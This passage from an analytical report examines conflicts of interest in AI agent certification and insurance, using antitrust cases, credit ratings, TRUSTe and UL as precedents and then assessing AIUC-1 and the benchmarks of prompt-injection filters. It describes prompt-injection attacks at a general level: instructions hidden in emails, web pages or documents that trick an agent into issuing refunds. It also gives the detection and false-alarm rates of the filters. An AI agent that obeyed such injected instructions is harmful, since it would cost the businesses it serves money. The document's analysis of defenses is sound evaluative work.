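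Neither decision makes it unlawful to argue for a standard that suits one's own product. In *Hydrolevel*, the Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in safety. In *Allied Tube*, it declined to set general antitrust rules for private standard setting. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, had supported Indian Head's appeal in the lower court, but they wrote in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* that giving a standards body accurate information about safety problems in a competitor's product would generally be lawful. Similarly, the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) describes service on a standards committee as ethical, and valuable to society, when the committee balances the interested parties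 and they disclose their interests and act in good faith.

Suppose a company that sells output filters for AI agents gives a standards committee accurate data on the attacks its filters stop, and the committee then requires filters. A rival that sells access controls probably has no legal case, even if its product reduces the risk just as well. If an employee of the filter company sits on the committee and secretly writes both a question about the rival's product and the official answer, the rival has a case much like Hydrolevel's, possibly against the standards body too. If the company pays a hundred people to join the standards body and vote, the rival's case resembles Indian Head's.

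Antitrust law helps even less against a standard that is too weak. Both plaintiffs were companies that had lost sales, but a standard that every vendor can easily meet shuts no one out of the market, and the people it fails to protect have no lost sales to sue over. The part of the Sherman Act at issue in both cases also requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, so it may be harder to use against a company that writes a standard on its own.

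Liability can also discourage useful work. In his dissent in *Hydrolevel*, Justice Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to potentially crippling damages. He suggested that it might stop answering questions to protect itself. ASME published its answers instead, but a young AI standards body with little money might well stop answering.

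### Credit ratings above the model

Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other debts and sold investors claims on the income in slices called tranches. The top tranche had the first claim on the money, so it could earn the highest rating, AAA, even when the underlying loans were risky. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of this kind, and some CDOs consisted of tranches from other pools. Under the issuer-pays model, the issuers of these securities paid the agencies that rated them.

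Credit rating agencies used computer models to estimate how much of each collateralized debt obligation (CDO) deserved an AAA rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency frequently made favorable adjustments beyond its main model, which led to larger and larger AAA tranches. In a hypothetical $500 million CDO, if the model supports an AAA rating for 70 percent of the debt and the agency approves 80 percent, $50 million is rated AAA without the model's support.

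Adjustments alone prove little, because a good analyst should sometimes overrule a model. But the largest adjustments went to the CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Griffin and Tang also found that other likely factors did not easily explain the adjustments.

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The ratings division rated new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The ratings division made more favorable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most from them were more likely to be downgraded later. Changes in the underlying assets, long gaps between the two departments' reports, and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference.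 If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7 percent of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria. The yields on new CDOs didn't reflect the difference, so investors don't seem to have noticed it.

More than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis affected securities rated AAA, according to Benmelech in *The Credit Rating Crisis*. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which Benmelech considers suggestive evidence that issuers shopped for ratings. The published version (2010) puts Citigroup's losses on CDOs backed by such securities at $34.1 billion by October 2008. It also notes that the rating agencies relied on simulations prone to model errors. Bias was therefore only part of the problem, since an honest agency using the same model would still have given many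 bad ratings.

*Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (Zhou and Kumar, 2012) reports that several congressional investigations found that the agencies had played a significant role in the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for tighter regulation and more disclosure, and proposed to hold agencies liable for erroneous ratings.

AI assessors could make similar behavior easier to detect. An assessor that sometimes overrules its own test results can record each exception and the reason, so an outsider can check whether the exceptions mostly help the systems with the worst scores. The comparison of the two departments also supports having a second auditor repeat a sample of the first one's work.

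However, Griffin and Tang had hundreds of similar products, a numerical model to compare with the ratings, and a crash that exposed the bad ones within a few years. AI assessors examine far fewer frontier systems, and their methods change from one to the next. Even a complete list of exceptions might be too short to reveal a pattern.

### Privacy seals

TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, wrote the requirements for the seals, certified the sites, handled complaints about them and charged them up to $7,999 a year. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy regulation the FTC was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

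Edelman compared sites with and without seals, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a new email address in each web form and measured how much junk mail followed. It also checked the programs it found for spyware by installing them on virtual computers. The sample of about half a million popular websites also allowed a comparison with BBBOnLine, a competing privacy seal.

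| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. Its members seemed to do better than other sites, but with only three untrustworthy members, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its checks were slow, and it issued only 631 certificates before it closed the program to new applicants.

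TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which dubious sites could exploit while users were slow to notice. TRUSTe seldom punished members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its privacy practices.

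The study has some weaknesses. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. SiteAdvisor penalized sites for junk mail and advertising software that TRUSTe's rules allowed, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's findings, because a certifier can improve each site a little and still attract applicants that are worse than average.

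In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, although it had told the public that it recertified every company each year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had failed to make clients stop describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

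TRUSTe replied that the skipped reviews were less than 10 percent of those due and involved clients with multiyear contracts, according to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). In 2017 it settled another case with New York's attorney general over an allegation that it had failed to scan most or all of 32 customers' websites for tracking software on their children's pages, the law firm Hunton (2017) reports.

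TRUSTe's case is the closest of these to a certificate for AI agents, because a private company wrote the requirements, sold the certificate and depended on renewals. Skipped reviews would matter more in AI, because the model behind an agent can change several times a year. But a business buying an AI agent has more bargaining power than a website visitor, because it can ask to see the test report and refuse to buy without one.

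The FTC's case also depended on TRUSTe's promise of annual reviews. A certifier that promises only one check, or that faithfully applies weak requirements, may not be deceiving anyone. Laws against deception can therefore make a certifier keep its promises without ensuring that its standard is good.

### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) also combined several roles, but its early funders had a different interest in the results. Its early financial support came from the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and another insurers' association, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history. UL's founder, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. He opened a small laboratory and signed his first test report in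 March 1894. UL published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 and has created more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

Fire insurers lost money when a dangerous device passed a test, because they had to pay for the fires. Unlike M&M or Allied, they had no product of their own to protect. They might have preferred standards that were too strict, since other people paid for the precautions, but they had little reason to want dangerous devices to pass. Fires were also common and visible enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes.

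The evidence for UL's success is thinner than the evidence against TRUSTe. Much of the history comes from UL itself, and one fair without a major fire isn't enough to show that inspections prevented one. UL also came to work for industries with an interest in its results. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* lists a fire test of hollow concrete building units that UL conducted between 1922 and 1924 for the American Concrete Institute and two trade associations, including one for cement makers.

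Insurers aren't always impartial either. Hardin worked for a boiler insurer when he wrote the answer that damaged Hydrolevel. Good laboratories can also spread the effects of a flawed standard. The Supreme Court noted in *Allied Tube* that laboratories such as UL normally refused to list electrical products that didn't meet the code, so the steel companies' four-vote victory could also keep plastic conduit off the laboratories' lists.

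An insurer that pays when a certified AI agent fails would have a similar reason to test it properly. Like reputation, this incentive should be weaker for rare disasters, because insurers have few past claims to learn from. A policy also has a maximum payout, so if an agent with $10 million of cover causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial stake in the other $990 million.

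## Can one company write, test, certify and insure against the same AI standard?

AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, has the same roles TRUSTe had and also sells insurance. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives the company a reason to perform its other roles honestly, because careless certification would lead to claims. If they are right, combining the roles could make the certificate more trustworthy than one from an assessor with nothing at stake.

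AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Emergence, one of its investors, sees the potential for AIUC to become "the adoption layer for AI agents" (*Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*). AIUC therefore has an interest in issuing certificates beyond the fees, because a start-up's value depends on growth and each new certificate holder makes it harder for the next company to go without one.

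### From application to insurance policy

AIUC publishes the standard openly, updates it every quarter and earns its money from the services around it. A company that wants a certificate usually goes through six steps:

1. The company decides which agent to submit. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, writes that clients with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff compare the client's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help the client close the gaps.
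3. An accredited auditor, which the client chooses, assesses the controls.
4. AIUC attacks the agent in technical tests, which it repeats at least every quarter.
5. AIUC reviews the evidence and issues a certificate, which is valid for 12 months.
6. The client can buy insurance. AIUC designs and prices the policy, and a licensed insurer issues it.

In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC confirmed the division of work between itself and the auditors. Schellman says the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks.

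The client pays for certification and, if it wants insurance, the premium. Mindgard reports that there is no list price and that the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the choice of auditor and the amount of repair work. AIUC keeps a commission on the premium.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. Auditors normally get their accreditation from a body that doesn't sell the certificates. Schellman, for example, certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 under accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body. Its AIUC-1 audits, however, depend on AIUC's approval. An auditor that thought AIUC's technical tests were too easy might hesitate to say so, because AIUC could end its accreditation.

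The repair work raises the problem of self-review. AIUC helps a client fix its agent and then tests the result, so a failure could reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Some of this is unavoidable, since an assessor has to tell the client about any fault it finds. But designing a permission system to stop an agent from issuing unauthorized refunds goes further than reporting that the agent can issue them. According to Sensiba, auditors also help clients prepare by working with them to gather evidence and identify gaps.

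### How large the scheme is

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification. AIUC released a new version of the standard on July 15, 2026, so those numbers may have changed. The scheme has also created work for consultants like Cabahu, who gain when the requirements are hard to meet without help.

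The tests include more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Mindgard cautions that this number refers to coverage across categories of attack, not 5,000 different techniques. Many scenarios can be versions of a single attack, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A tester can put the same instruction into an email, a web page and a document in another language. Buyers need scenarios that fit the agent's own tools and permissions, since a voice agent and a coding agent fail in different ways.

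Several auditors now compete for the work. Schellman was the only one at first, but Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4, and the British Standards Institution also offers certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

Announcements name at least eight certificate holders. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first. KPMG lists itself, the customer-service agent Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. The audit-software company Fieldguide earned its certificate in May 2026, and the finance-software company BlackLine followed in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

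Many certified companies claim to be the first of their kind to earn the certificate. KPMG says it is the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified agent, BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform" and Fieldguide the first AI platform in audit and advisory. These announcements suggest that the certificate is already useful in marketing, whether or not it improves safety.

### Contributors, auditors and customers

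ElevenLabs gave technical advice on the standard, earned the first certificate under it and bought the first insurance policy based on it. The policy covers financial losses from an agent's hallucinations (confident false statements) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

Mindgard reports that AIUC added a large group of controls for voice agents in January 2026. The news about ElevenLabs's policy followed in February. The timing may have an innocent explanation, since voice agents were spreading quickly and few companies know more than ElevenLabs about how they fail. These reports don't show that ElevenLabs drafted the voice controls or that the controls favor its products. A competitor could check for favoritism by testing whether a voice agent with a different design can meet the controls at a similar cost.

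KPMG may end up with even more roles. It holds a certificate and is joining the AIUC-1 Consortium, the group of security executives who advise on the standard. In the same announcement, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani speaks of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG becomes an accredited auditor, it will help shape the requirements, sell audits against them and rely on AIUC's judgment of KPMG's own agent.

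Schellman, an accounting firm, audited Fieldguide for its AIUC-1 certificate, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide sells AI agents to accounting firms, so the two companies belong to the same small market. That alone doesn't make the audit unreliable, but it would be useful to know whether the auditor buys software from its client.

The consortium has grown quickly. On becoming an auditor, Schellman reported that it had more than 60 security leaders, and KPMG later reported more than 250. Many of them work for companies that buy agents and would suffer if the agents failed, which offers some protection against a weak standard, but others have products to sell. Mindgard lists Microsoft and Cisco among the technical contributors and says companies can use AIUC-1 to put Cisco's AI security framework into practice. AIUC still publishes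 the final text, so the consortium's size is weak evidence of how much power its members have.

AIUC has also gained recognition from two established organisations. On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 trustmark in STAR, its public registry of cloud providers and their security credentials. The trustmark makes a certificate easier to find but doesn't involve a second assessment. The alliance also isn't a complete outsider, since Sensiba names it among the organisations that helped develop AIUC-1.

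In October, AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's existing framework for reports on a company's security controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

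The AICPA could supply the long experience of setting rules for auditors that AIUC lacks. But it represents the accountants who would sell the new service, and its oversight hasn't solved every problem with SOC 2. Zeltser writes that auditors who promise a "fast and easy" report have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

### What the critics object to

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three structural concerns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, one of which is scope. AIUC-1 didn't define "AI agent" when he reviewed it, so a vendor could decide what counted as an agent and which one to submit. If a company sells an assistant that answers questions and can also issue refunds, but the audit covers only the version without the refund tool, the certificate is accurate but useless to a customer who plans to turn refunds on.

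AIUC seems to understand the difficulty. In its submission to the FSB, it proposed separate definitions of an AI agent and the wider system around it, which includes the model, prompts, data, tools, permissions and human oversight. It also recommended recording exactly which configuration an assessor examined. Publishing those details with every AIUC-1 certificate would resolve most of Zeltser's objection. For now, he advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

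Zeltser also worries that the vendor being certified chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. A vendor can look for an auditor who will accept a thin policy document, but it can't shop for easier technical tests, because AIUC runs them all. If splitting up AIUC's roles let vendors choose their testers too, they could shop for easier tests as well.

How much the tests protect buyers depends on how many controls they cover. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society parts of the standard, which depend heavily on judgment. Mindgard says adversarial testing is needed to meet the safety requirements. Both could be right if the tests cover some safety controls and others need only documentation, so a buyer would have to check each control.

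It is also not entirely clear what happens after a failed test. Mindgard found no public procedure for repairs or a grace period. A failed quarterly retest puts the certificate at risk, but AIUC apparently has some discretion over how long a paying client may keep it. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

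The security researcher Zack Korman objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that combining the roles gives AIUC a conflict of interest at every stage, according to summaries by Zeltser and Mindgard. Mike Kim, who runs the AI governance consultancy Mycroft.io, takes a milder view. He told Mindgard that, before committing, every buyer should understand that the certifier and insurer are the same company.

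Korman describes AIUC's position accurately, but how much harm it does depends on which roles are combined. A company that tests agents will learn how they fail, which should help it write better requirements. Repairing an agent and then certifying it has no such benefit for the public. AIUC could leave repairs to other firms and keep its testing business, with little loss to the quality of the standard.

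UL and the British Standards Institution also combine roles, as AIUC does. Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* describes a company that arranges AI insurance backed by larger insurers, including Chaucer and Axis Capital. According to Agentinsured-eu, an anonymous website about AI insurance, Armilla both evaluates AI systems and decides whether to insure them. AIUC stands out because it holds so many of the roles, including control over who may audit.

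### AIUC's advice to financial regulators

AIUC's submission to the FSB shows how a vendor's interest and a good argument can point the same way. The FSB was consulting on how banks and other financial institutions should adopt AI. AIUC suggested three additions, which it said would strengthen the existing draft without prescribing a particular certificate:

- Independent challenge of high-risk AI should include performance tests and evidence that controls work.
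- Skilled people outside the development team should review those tests in the setting where the institution will use the system.
- Institutions should not treat a provider's certificate as proof that their own use of the system is safe.

AIUC would probably benefit if the FSB adopted these suggestions, because they would make assessments of whole agents, which AIUC sells, more important than assessments of models or management systems. AIUC also recommended targeted reassessment after material changes, such as a new model, prompt, tool, permission or security threat. Since agents change constantly, this could create a lot of repeat work for assessors.

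The advice is still sensible. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may cause losses after a bank connects it to a payment system, and the bank may learn little about the model it uses now from a test done last spring. AIUC also made points that could lose it business. It accepted that a bank's own staff could do the review if they were competent and independent, and it warned that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

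AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance and called its recommendations vendor-neutral for that reason. Its statement of interest covers its roles in testing and certification but doesn't mention insurance, so a regulator who read only that statement wouldn't know that AIUC also stands to earn money from insurance. AIUC also used its own control numbers in a worked example about unauthorised refunds and sent the FSB the full AIUC-1 requirements as supplementary material. Neither is improper, but both help make AIUC-1 the obvious choice for a bank that wants to follow the advice.

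### Would insurance losses punish a lax certifier?

AIUC's critics compare it to the credit rating agencies, and AIUC itself modelled the standard partly on Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest. Its founders reply that rating agencies had little to lose from a bad rating, while losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

That depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurance carrier. AIUC works as a managing general agent, which means it designs and prices policies and commits a licensed insurer to provide the coverage. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. The insurer pays the claims, and AIUC keeps its commission. AIUC may also receive a contingent commission, a bonus that shrinks when claims are high.

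Claims therefore fall mainly on AIUC's partners. AIUC bears some of the loss, but much less than an insurer that carries the whole risk. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $80,000 in fees and commission when an agent passes, and certifying a weak agent adds $500,000 to expected claims. AIUC would profit from certifying the weak agent unless its share of those added claims were at least 16 percent, or $80,000.

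| Share of added claims that AIUC bears | Expected cost to AIUC | AIUC's expected gain from a lax pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 16% | $80,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | −$420,000 |

A contingent commission may not provide a steady 16 percent. Suppose AIUC receives a fifth of the profit on all its policies. If the insurer expects a profit of $300,000 this year, AIUC's expected bonus is $60,000. Unless the contract carries losses into later years, a disastrous claim can't cost AIUC more than that bonus, so it would be at least $20,000 ahead after passing a company too leniently.

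The insurance is also optional, and an uninsured agent can fail without costing AIUC or its partners anything in claims. If only one weak agent in ten had a policy, average claims would fall from $500,000 to $50,000 per certificate. If AIUC still earned $80,000 on average, it would profit from lax certification even if it paid all the claims itself.

Even if every certified agent had insurance, the certificate could mislead the public, because an insurer needs to know how risky an agent is but doesn't need it to be safe. If AIUC's tests showed that an agent was weak, AIUC could still issue the certificate and either raise the premium by, say, $500,000 or exclude the most likely failure from the policy. That would protect the insurer, but the public, which relies on the certificate, would not see the added risk reflected in it.

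For this reason, the policy's terms may be more informative than the certificate. Neely suggests that company directors ask their AI vendors who insures them and what the policy excludes. A customer could also ask what the maximum payout is and whether the premium rose after the last tests. If two AI agents have the same certificate but one costs three times as much to insure for the same work, the difference is worth investigating.

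AIUC's defense is stronger when it relies on the insurers who pay claims, because they have a direct reason to check its work and can refuse to renew their arrangement with it. Agentinsured-eu explains that in a typical arrangement at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, the insurer limits what the insurance agent may sell and keeps the right to audit its decisions. Suppose AIUC expects to earn $5 million in future commission from a partner, and a lax pass raises the chance of losing that partner by two percentage points. The expected cost is $100,000, more than the $80,000 gain.

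That protection requires the insurer to understand AI agents well enough to notice a weak test. Insurers work with specialists like AIUC partly because they lack this knowledge. They may discover a weak test only after claims arrive, and by then AIUC could have issued many more certificates using the same method. Insurers could reduce this risk by hiring another company to retest a sample of certified agents.

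### Insurers as a check on AI developers

Some people want insurers to play a larger role in holding AI developers to safety standards. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC's co-founder Dattani (2026) proposes that the leading developers form a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, with the developers' own money at stake.

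A mutual would fix one weakness in AIUC's arrangement. If one member released a dangerous model, its competitors would share the losses, so they would have a reason to demand better controls. They would also have the technical knowledge to recognise a poor safety test. But the members would run the body that judges them, so a few large developers could agree on requirements that all of them already meet, or make membership expensive for a newcomer.

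A mutual insurer would need standards and tests, which Dattani's company, AIUC, could supply. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC has also published a study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers, brokers and universities. These co-authors know the technology, but their employers have a financial interest in how insurers price it.

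The study found that insurers may already be covering AI failures without realising it. Ordinary policies for cyberattacks, company directors, general liability and technology errors often neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. An insurer with this "silent" cover can face claims it didn't price into its premiums. It also can't discipline a developer over a risk it doesn't know it has accepted, so a policy isn't evidence that the insurer has examined the AI.

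Emergence uses cyber insurance as the model when it describes AIUC's business, so it is discouraging that cyber insurance appears on that list. Cyber insurers have more experience than most in pricing software failures, yet they too may have taken on AI risk without charging for it. Some insurers are now making their terms clearer. CFC, for example, is adding explicit AI cover to its technology policies.

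Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American policy research institute CSIS, describes a current wave of AI exclusions. If a law required developers to have insurance and few companies were willing to sell it, those companies would effectively decide which models could be released. They would also have great power over the controls that developers use, and a company that supplied them with standards and tests would share that power. If the law instead accepted any policy, developers could buy one with a low payout and a long list of exclusions.

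Insurance works best for losses that are fairly common, independent of each other and small enough for an insurer to pay, such as wrong refunds and minor data leaks. Insurers can count these losses, compare the AI agents that caused them and adjust their prices. Over time, this should show which controls reduce losses, including controls that AIUC didn't choose or that earn nobody a fee.

Failures of widely used models are harder to insure because they can happen all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each covering one AI agent for up to $10 million, and each agent has a 1 percent chance per year of a failure that uses up its policy. Expected claims are $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is less than 0.1 percent. If all the agents run on one model and fail together because of the same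 flaw, there is a 1 percent chance each year of $1 billion in claims. AIUC made a related point to the FSB when it recommended that authorities track how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform.

Current policies are also small compared with the damage some people fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts AI cover at $9 million to $50 million a policy. Neely's account of the case for AIUC includes the possibility of a $20 coding agent causing $200 million of damage. Even the largest policy would cover only a quarter of that loss. If courts could make the developer pay the rest, it would still have a reason to prevent the damage.

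CSIS proposes a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that law, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share larger losses, up to a cap on their total liability. A backstop could persuade insurers to stay in the market. But if the government pays for the worst accidents, insurers have less reason to prevent them, so the backstop would need its own safety conditions. CSIS also recommends that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and speed up work on standards for them to use. Insurers would then have evidence from assessors who don't depend on a commission, provided those assessors are also independent of the companies they judge.

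## Why are some AI safety controls promoted as sufficient?

Insurers, auditors and buyers can only ask for AI safety controls they have heard of, and they hear most about the ones somebody sells. A company that makes a filter will pay to advertise it. No vendor earns revenue when a developer delays a release, a bank decides not to let its AI agent make payments, or a hospital waits a year for the results of an outside study. These measures may reduce risk more than a filter would, but they require time or money from the customer.

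This selection effect can mislead buyers even if nobody lies. Suppose ten controls would make an AI agent safer, but only four of them are products. If the four vendors describe their products accurately and nobody promotes the other six, buyers will get a distorted picture of their options.

The neglected controls can matter more than the promoted ones. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times a year to trick a customer-service agent into issuing a refund, and the agent would comply one time in ten. A filter that stops 98 percent of the attempts lets 20 through, and about two succeed. If the agent can refund up to $50,000, the company could lose about $100,000. With no filter but a $50 limit on refunds, about 100 attempts succeed, and the company loses up to about $5,000. With both controls, it loses up to about $100. The filter helps a great deal, but the limit reduces losses more, and vendors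 have little to sell when a customer only needs to change a setting.

Products also spread because they are convenient. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes three families of defense against prompt injection. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions, or add a detector that screens text and drops whatever looks like an attack. A detector is the simplest to add because a company doesn't have to change its existing agent or model. *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, describes filters as the most common defense but says they fall short, and suggests alternatives that include containing damage.

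### From a threat list to a sales claim

A public list of threats can be the first step in promoting a filter, which is a partial measure, as a complete solution. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list. *OWASP LLM01:2025*, a security blog post, quotes OWASP's statement that it is unclear whether "fool-proof" prevention exists. OWASP recommends several defenses, including limits on the model's behavior, input and output filters, and adversarial testing. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, these defenses won't eliminate the problem.

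Lakera, which sells a filter called Lakera Guard, published a benchmark called the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) in 2024 and describes it as a "neutral" way to compare such products. Lakera chose the 3,007 English inputs, which include attacks from public datasets and its own database, ordinary chats and documents, and harmless text that resembles an attack. It keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train a filter on them, although researchers can request access. Lakera promises never to train its own filter directly on them.

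Lakera (2024) published results in which Lakera Guard came first with 98.1 percent. Amazon's filter scored 92.8 percent, Meta's 90.4 percent and Microsoft's 84.3 percent. Lakera tested the products at different times, Microsoft's in April 2024 and Amazon's in February 2025. It also scored Meta's filter only on detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

Lakera's sales page, *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, advertises a PINT score of 97.7 percent under the words "Best Prompt Defense". It says that OWASP's list guides the product's capabilities and calls the product a "360-degree security solution". The page omits OWASP's doubt about whether prompt injection can be prevented, and a customer could easily assume that OWASP had tested the filter.

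Lakera could keep its promise about training and still have a subtler advantage. According to the sales page, Lakera Guard draws on databases that include attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick an AI. Some of the PINT inputs come from the same game, so the filter could have learned from attacks much like those in the test without being trained on the test itself.

### How filters perform on other people's tests

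In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) tested Lakera Guard independently at the University of Edinburgh. They found 13 security tools but could evaluate only seven, because many sellers of proprietary tools didn't take part. Of the 500 test prompts, 379 were attacks and 121 were harmless. Lakera Guard caught 190 of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7 of the harmless prompts. When the researchers added the instructions of the application under attack, it caught 269 and wrongly flagged 17.

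Lakera Guard was still one of the two best tools overall, but a buyer who had seen only the PINT score would probably have expected it to miss far fewer attacks than it did. The test was small, and Lakera has had time to improve the product since. On an older public dataset, Lakera Guard reached 87.9 percent accuracy, though Palit and Woods suggest that this dataset had simpler attacks and that sellers may have trained their tools on it.

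Palit and Woods also asked whether companies need separate security tools, since developers could make the models more secure. They concluded that the tools are useful, partly because companies modify models or build their own. When they used an ordinary chatbot as a filter, it caught 94 percent of the attacks but also flagged 44 percent of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless for most businesses.

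GuardionAI, another filter seller, has its own ranking, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Its filter comes first with 86.3 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Amazon's filter, which scored 92.8 percent on Lakera's test, gets 10.8 percent, and Lakera Guard is ranked fifth without a score. The two tests use different prompts and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but each seller came first on its own test.

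Some of the gap comes from how readily each filter flags text. In GuardionAI's test, Amazon's filter caught 5.7 percent of attacks and flagged 0.3 percent of harmless text, while GuardionAI's own filter flagged 16.3 percent of harmless text. A seller can improve either number at the expense of the other. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a competing filter, therefore includes comparisons at matching false-alarm rates. It also treats results from sellers' self-evaluations as upper bounds.

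Liu did the same for 15 detectors, setting each to flag 1 percent of harmless text. The table gives the share of attacks that three of them caught at that setting. BIPIA is a benchmark of emails, tables and code, while AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the kind of text AI agents receive from their tools.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
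| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, and its developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. Horizon-Labs's training data didn't overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it resembled the text that agents read. A filter can therefore work well when its training data resembles the text it has to screen, and a high score on the wrong benchmark is little evidence that it will.

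False alarms can be just as harmful. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack. It would have stopped 59.8 percent of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking the agent. A company whose filter blocked that much legitimate work might well turn it off.

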